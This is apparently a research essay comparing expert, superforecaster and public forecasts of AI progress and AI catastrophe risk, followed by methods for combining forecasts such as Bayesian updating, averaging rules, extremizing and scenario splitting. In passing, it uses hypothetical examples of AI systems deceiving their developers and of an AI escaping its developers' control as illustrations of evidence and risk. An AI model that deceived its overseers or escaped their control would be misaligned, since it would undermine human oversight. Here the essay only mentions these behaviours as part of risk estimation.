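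About 7% of the 4,013 people on the institute's lists took part, and only 3% of those from industry did. This rate is lower than in AI Impacts' survey of researchers, so the panel has its own self-selection problem. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited. The institute defined such ties very broadly, including anyone whose work focused on AI safety or whose employer had received money from the movement. The 28% therefore isn't comparable with the tournament's 42%, which includes only people who had been to a meetup.

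To correct the imbalance, the institute gave each person with such ties about half the usual weight and everyone else slightly more. It made similar corrections for age, experience, employment at a leading AI company and several other traits. The typical forecast didn't change, and the largest change in any expert forecast was 0.38 standard deviations.

This is good evidence that effective altruists didn't distort the panel's forecasts of AI progress, but it is weak evidence about forecasts of risk, because the first three surveys covered general progress, science, and the adoption of AI. A safety researcher and an economist could both expect AI to assist with 18% of American work hours in 2030, the panel's median forecast, and still disagree about whether it will kill anyone.

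The institute again recruited the superforecasters through Good Judgment. It invited 67 and 60 took part, so refusals can hardly have biased that group. Most of the panel's 1,400 members of the public had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies, and the institute weights their answers to match the American population.

On AI progress, this broader group of experts mostly agreed with the superforecasters. Murphy and colleagues compared 68 forecasts and found no statistically significant difference between the groups in 69% of them. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts in 26% and more in 4%. Some differences were large. The median expert expected driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 8%. But superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to earn 45% of the sales of recently approved drugs in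 2040, while experts expected 25%.

An expert's field made little difference either. Of 408 comparisons between the four fields, 32 showed statistically significant differences, when chance alone would produce about 20. The samples are too small to rule out modest differences, but economists weren't consistently skeptical and people in the industry weren't consistently optimistic.

People within the same group disagree far more than the groups' medians do. In late 2025, the panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* forecast how well AI would do on a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a score of 33% by the end of 2030, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament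 varied much more. Leaving out seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of participants gave estimates from about one in a million to 37%, a far wider range than the eightfold gap between the two medians.

### Dates for AGI

The panel's median dates for AGI, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assume that it arrives before 2100. The median forecaster in each group thought that 80% likely. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, under the same assumption, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% to remove the assumption gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts even odds in the late 2050s rather than in 2050.

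These dates can't be compared directly with those from 2022. The tournament experts' median date for an AI system with a long list of advanced abilities was 2046, and *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* gives 2060 for the superforecasters. The new dates are thirteen years earlier for superforecasters and four years later for experts. But the 2022 dates didn't assume that the technology would arrive, and the 2026 question was about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is built.

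Definitions matter even more. The superforecasters gave even odds of "advanced AI" by 2060, but when the institute used a stricter definition in its follow-up survey, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070.

Comparing two groups that answered the same question is safer. In 2022 the experts expected advanced AI to arrive fourteen years earlier than the superforecasters did, but in 2026 the superforecasters' date was three years earlier than the experts'. The superforecasters may have changed their minds, or the 2026 experts may expect slower progress than the 2022 experts did.

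### The same people nine months later

The LEAP panel can partly separate these explanations, because many of its members have answered the same question twice. The question was about AI's likely impact by 2040, on the scale that puts electricity at level 8 and credit cards, a "technology of the decade", at level 7. The table shows the average answers of the experts and superforecasters who took part both times, along with the public's average answers.

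| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters fell from 0.36 to 0.17 levels. The averages cover the same people on both dates, so recruitment can't explain the change. The superforecasters moved towards the experts, whose average was rising.

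About 74% of individuals stayed within one level of their earlier answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The change is clearer in the level each person thought most likely. In 2025 superforecasters most often chose a technology of the decade, but by 2026 they most often chose a technology of the century, such as electricity.

But both surveys came after the institute had replaced the tournament's experts with the LEAP panel. They show that people changed their minds between 2025 and 2026, but they don't show how much of the difference between 2022 and 2025 came from asking different experts.

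The superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's impact the most, and they were also the most optimistic about it. About 70% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of the experts and 42% of the public.

### Large accidents and catastrophes

Despite their optimism elsewhere, the superforecasters gave a 70% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasters most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

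In the same survey, the panel estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined by the same threshold as in 2022. The experts answered separately for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The table compares their medians with those from the tournament, which did not specify how fast AI would progress.

| AI catastrophe by | LEAP experts, slow progress | LEAP experts, rapid progress | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI experts, 2022 |
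|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 0.73% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 2.13% | 12% |

For 2050 and 2100, the LEAP experts' forecasts resemble those of the tournament's superforecasters if they assume slow progress and those of its AI experts if they assume rapid progress. The resemblance may be a coincidence. In the survey after the tournament, asking both groups to assume the same date for AGI removed only a small part of the gap, so different expectations about speed probably weren't its main cause.

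The LEAP experts' estimate of 10% by 2100, which assumes rapid progress, is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave without that assumption. On a similar question without the assumption, the LEAP experts' median was 5%. The concerned group in the 2023 project lowered its median for existential catastrophe only from 25% to 20%. The fall from 12% to 5% is therefore probably due more to which experts the institute asked than to experts becoming less worried about AI. However, the tournament had so few AI experts that their median was imprecise.

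The institute's summary gives median estimates of catastrophe risk only for experts. If superforecasters still put the risk at 2.13%, as they did in 2022, the ratio of the experts' estimate to theirs has fallen from nearly six to a little over two. But superforecasters have since changed their views on AI's impact so much that their 2022 risk estimate may be out of date too.

The meaning of "caused by AI" may also have shifted since 2022. The median expert attributed 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. The experts who gave the highest shares argued that AI is becoming part of every possible route to catastrophe. If a government starts a nuclear war because of bad advice from an AI system, one forecaster may count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear one. Forecasters had less reason to consider such cases in 2022, when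 few organisations relied on AI for advice.

### The most worried experts

The highest estimates come from people who work on preventing the danger. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people due to attend, whom they describe as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability that humanity will go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

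Their median date for AGI, 2033, was also much earlier than the LEAP panel's. Their definition was harder to meet in one respect, since it covered more than 90% of all jobs, including physical ones. Several respondents said they would have given earlier dates for desk work alone. But the forecasts were for when such automation would be possible, not when a panel would agree that it had happened.

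Their 25% can't go in the table above because it isn't limited to AI and includes futures in which everyone survives but people no longer control what happens. One respondent put extinction below 10% and most of the remaining risk in permanent disempowerment. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. People who gave the same number may therefore have had very different futures in mind.

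The survey also doesn't represent everyone who studies AI risk. A critic complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from one social circle and had recommended essays by some of its best-known members. An organiser replied that many people had probably answered before reading the essays, but accepted that most of those invited were from that circle. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of the risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so the expected dates account for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

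The forecasting group Samotsvety, which also has many members from the effective altruism movement, gave forecasts closer to those of the safety leaders than to those of the tournament's superforecasters. This suggests social circle matters more than whether someone is called an expert or a forecaster. However, even the Samotsvety members without deep ties to the movement were much more worried than the superforecasters.

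The institute could test this, because it already records which LEAP experts have ties to effective altruism. It could publish separate estimates of catastrophe for experts with and without those ties, alongside the superforecasters' answers to the same question. If the experts without ties agree with the superforecasters, the 2022 gap was probably due mostly to who signed up. If their estimates are still several times higher, their knowledge of AI is a more likely explanation.

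## How to combine a base rate with crowd forecasts

Suppose a forecaster starts from a 1% base rate for an AI catastrophe and wants to know how strong the evidence must be to justify 10%. Under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the evidence must be 11 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't.

An alarming discovery is strong evidence of a coming catastrophe only if it would be rare in worlds where things turn out well. Imagine 10,000 worlds like ours, of which 100 (1%) are heading for catastrophe. Researchers in every world test whether AI systems deceive their developers. They find serious deception in 55 of the 100 doomed worlds and in 495 (5%) of the 9,900 safe ones. Of the 550 worlds with such a finding, 55 are doomed, so the finding raises the estimated risk from 1% to 10%. If researchers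 instead found deception in 40% of the safe worlds, the same finding would raise the estimate only to 1.4%.

Two findings that each multiply the odds by 11 would take the forecaster from 1% to 55%, but only if they are independent. If a second laboratory repeats the test on the same model and gets the same result, the forecaster learns little from it.

### Other people's forecasts as evidence

Farah also starts from 1%, reads some research you haven't seen, and ends up at 3%. Her odds have roughly tripled, so you can infer that what she read was about three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. If you trust her judgment and have no evidence of your own, your odds should triple too, to about 3%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes each forecast as a shared starting point plus the strength of the forecaster's own evidence, both measured in log odds.

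A base rate should change a crowd's forecast only if the crowd overlooked it or used a worse one. Farah has already used the base rate, so averaging her 3% with your 1% to get 2% would count it twice and discard part of what she learned. Mixing a base rate into a superforecaster median causes the same problem, since superforecasters usually start from base rates themselves.

To combine two people's forecasts, you need to know how much of their evidence is the same. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives an example. Someone picks one of two coins at random, a normal one or one with heads on both sides. Two people each see a flip of that coin land heads, and each correctly puts the chance that it is the two-headed coin at 2/3. The combined forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same flip and 4/5 if they saw different flips. Their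 individual forecasts are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only those forecasts can be right in both.

The starting point matters as well. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecasts for extinction caused by AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Suppose the two groups had started from the same base rate and then seen entirely separate evidence. Multiplying the starting odds by both groups' changes gives these results:

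| Shared starting point | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.1% |

The lowest base rate gives the highest combined forecast. If both groups started at 0.1%, both found evidence that extinction was more likely, and adding that evidence together raises the combined forecast. If both started at 10%, both found evidence that it was less likely, which lowers it. But the groups debated for months and read much of the same material, so their evidence overlaps and the starting point matters much less than it does in this calculation. We don't know how much less, or where either group started.

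### Two ways to average

Most people who combine forecasts take the arithmetic mean, which for 0.38% and 3% is about 1.7%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds, which for two forecasts means multiplying the odds and taking the square root. This gives about 1.1%.

The two rules differ much more when the forecasts are further apart. For forecasts of one in a million and 37%, which roughly bound the middle 90% of forecasts in the tournament, the arithmetic mean gives 18.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.08%.

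The same problem affects base rates. Freitas-Groff collected estimates of the share of other species' resources that a newly capable species takes over. The estimates ranged from less than one part in ten billion to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99% and their weighted geometric mean is 0.0141%, about 425 times lower. For extinction rates, he also had to replace zeros with the next-lowest value, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

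*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. Suppose one of several experts has taken everything into account, the others have nothing to add, and you can't tell which is which. Your probability should then be the plain average, because each expert is equally likely to be the informed one. The essay also shows that averaging log odds can give inconsistent results. Suppose exactly one of three events will happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. By symmetry, each event should get a third, but averaging log odds gives each 32.5%, which adds up to less than 100%. Rescaling the three answers to total 100% would raise the probability of each event merely because somebody had asked about the other two.

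The argument for the geometric method is that it responds to differences between very low forecasts. The arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.1% is about 5%, and so is the mean of 10% and one in a trillion, although the second pair of experts disagrees far more. A commenter on the essay simulated experts who look at a developing situation at different times. Those who looked later knew more and tended to give more extreme forecasts. The geometric method gave those experts more influence and was more accurate in the simulation. Readers also reported that it beats plain averaging on Metaculus questions.

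Two examples from the same comments show why neither rule is always right. In one, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million, and a tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would wrongly suggest that the tickets are a bargain. In the other, ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine work it out from the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth says one in ten and is the person to listen to, having looked up the sequence and found it in every variant of the Covid virus.

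The arithmetic mean seems better for combining reference classes, because Freitas-Groff's classes are competing answers to what AI resembles. A tiny share in one class pulls the geometric mean down sharply, even though it isn't strong evidence against the other classes. His averages also need some caution, because his geometric mean for states and corporations (29.4%) is higher than his arithmetic mean (20%), which is impossible if both use the same numbers and weights.

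The choice is less clear for the tournament's medians. If superforecasters and experts each hold part of the evidence, the geometric method has some appeal. But they had months to share evidence and still disagreed, apparently about how to interpret it. That is more like having two rival models and not knowing which is right, so 1.7% is probably the better summary. That figure still gives each group half the weight, which is a judgment about whom to trust that we have to make separately from choosing an averaging method.

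### Pushing the average further

The forecasters who won the intelligence agencies' tournament took an average and then extremized it, which usually meant pushing it towards 0 or 100%. In *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) explain why this can help. First, if the right answer is 99%, a forecast can be too high by at most one point but too low by many, so errors pull the mean, though not the median, towards the middle. Second, careful forecasters give less extreme forecasts because they know they are missing information, and this affects the median too. If they are all missing different information, the group as a whole can be more confident than any of its members.

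Baron and colleagues raise the odds to a power *a*. On 80 questions from the tournament's first year, the best value of *a* for the median forecast was 1.78 among people who rated themselves more expert on a question and 2.34 among the rest. The self-rated experts presumably hedged less because they thought they knew more.

Raising the odds of the AI experts' 3% forecast to the power 1.78 gives 0.2%. This assumes that the experts started from 50%, so that their 3% reflects strong evidence against extinction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) instead defines extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix, Arizona, on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though it is closer to 50%. If the AI experts started from 1%, their 3% reflects evidence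 for extinction, and extremizing with the same power raises it to 6.9%. The adjusted forecast therefore depends on the experts' starting point, which nobody recorded.

Lichtendahl and colleagues move the average forecast away from the base rate to correct the double counting described above. Each expert's forecast gives the base rate some weight, so an average of two forecasts "double counts the prior information". Their formula removes the extra weight, and it beat existing methods at predicting which home loans would default and which used cars would be defective. They could easily calculate a base rate in both cases because they had records of more than a million loans and about 73,000 used-car purchases. They also found that the more information experts share, the less one should extremize the average, and that sometimes one should move it back towards the base rate.

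In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) compared ways of combining expert forecasts in the worst case, when an adversary chooses what each expert knows. They scored each method by its improvement over the base rate, as a share of the improvement that someone with all the experts' information could achieve. With two experts, following one at random guarantees 50%, averaging their forecasts guarantees about 71%, and extremizing, which moves the average further from a known base rate, guarantees 76%.

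Those guarantees require that each additional expert adds less than the one before. Suppose two people each see one of two tossed coins, and the question is whether the coins match. Each says 50%, but together they know the answer. Similarly, an engineer may know whether an AI system could escape its developers' control, and a security official may know whether the government could then contain it. Averaging their forecasts would be much less useful than having them talk to each other.

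For AI extinction, then, the case for extremizing is weak. The forecasters share much of their information, and nobody knows their starting points.

### Splitting the risk by scenario

Another way to combine sources is to use different ones for different parts of the problem. The LEAP panel's experts gave a median probability of 2% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute describes AI in the slow scenario as a capable assistant, and in the rapid one as a match for the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. If *w* is the chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is

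*w* × 10% + (1 − *w*) × 2%.

A 25% chance of rapid progress gives an overall forecast of 4%, and a 75% chance gives 8%. Two people who accept the experts' conditional forecasts but disagree sharply about the speed of progress will therefore have overall forecasts that differ by only a factor of two.

This leaves out the panel's middle scenario, moderate progress, for which the institute's summary gives no risk figure. If slow progress has a 30% chance, moderate 45% and rapid 25%, and the risk under moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the total risk is between 4% and 7.6%. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so the 2% for slow progress has to cover futures in which AI advances quickly in the 2040s.

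The formula also treats medians as if they were one person's beliefs. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The table uses three invented experts to show how treating medians this way can mislead.

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid | Own overall risk |
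|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta | 0.5% | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Hugo | 2% | 3% | 25% | 2.3% |
| Irene | 5% | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| Median | 2% | 10% | 25% | 2.3% |

Putting the medians of the first three columns into the formula gives 4%, which none of the three experts believes and is nearly twice their median overall estimate. The institute could avoid this by calculating each expert's overall risk first and then combining the results.

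Splitting the forecast lets each part use the source that suits it. Trends are most useful for estimating the chance of rapid progress, because AI's abilities can be measured over time and 2030 is close enough to check. In the 2022 tournament, even the median of all forecasts didn't beat extending the trend. Base rates suit the slow scenario best, because AI that only assists people is much like earlier inventions. They can also help predict how quickly companies will adopt a technology and how governments will respond to accidents, since both have happened many times. Estimates of the risk under rapid progress rely most on expert judgment, because no trend connects test scores to catastrophes and the closest historical comparison is the arrival of a more capable species. The experts' 10% already reflects whatever history they considered, so averaging it with that comparison would count the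 history twice.

Splitting a forecast into parts also makes it easier to update. After the tournament, superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a 13% chance, and Hadshar gives their estimates of extinction by 2100 as 1% if AGI arrives by then and 0.225% overall. These figures imply a risk of about 0.11% if AGI doesn't arrive by 2070. If superforecasters now put AGI by 2070 at 70%, and nothing else has changed, their overall estimate should be about 0.7%, three times the old one. This calculation is rough because it again treats medians as one person's beliefs, and because the conditional question didn't specify AI as the cause of extinction.

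### One number or a range

Whether to report a range depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk of a catastrophe and cost 0.5% of what the catastrophe would destroy. The measure is worth buying if the risk is above 1%. A government that accepts the scenario split should buy it whether the risk is 4% or 8%, so it doesn't need to settle which is right. If it is choosing between the tournament's estimates of 0.38% and 3%, the answer depends on which group is right. If it has to decide today, it should use its best single estimate, perhaps the 1.7% average, and buy the measure.

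The range becomes valuable if the government can wait or change its mind later. A panel whose members all say 1.7% and a panel split between 0.38% and 3% have the same average, but evidence about which half of the split panel is right could reverse the decision. The government therefore has reason to pay for such evidence and to prefer measures it can cancel. A range is also more useful when the forecast has many readers, because a small charity and a national regulator will have different thresholds for acting.

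People who reject using these probabilities to set policy could still use a range to check whether a measure makes sense at both ends. But a range from one in a million to 37% would rule out almost nothing. A range is more useful if it includes the assumption behind each end, such as 4% if rapid progress has a one-in-four chance and 8% if it has a three-in-four chance. Readers can then decide which assumption they believe, and change their minds as 2030 gets closer.
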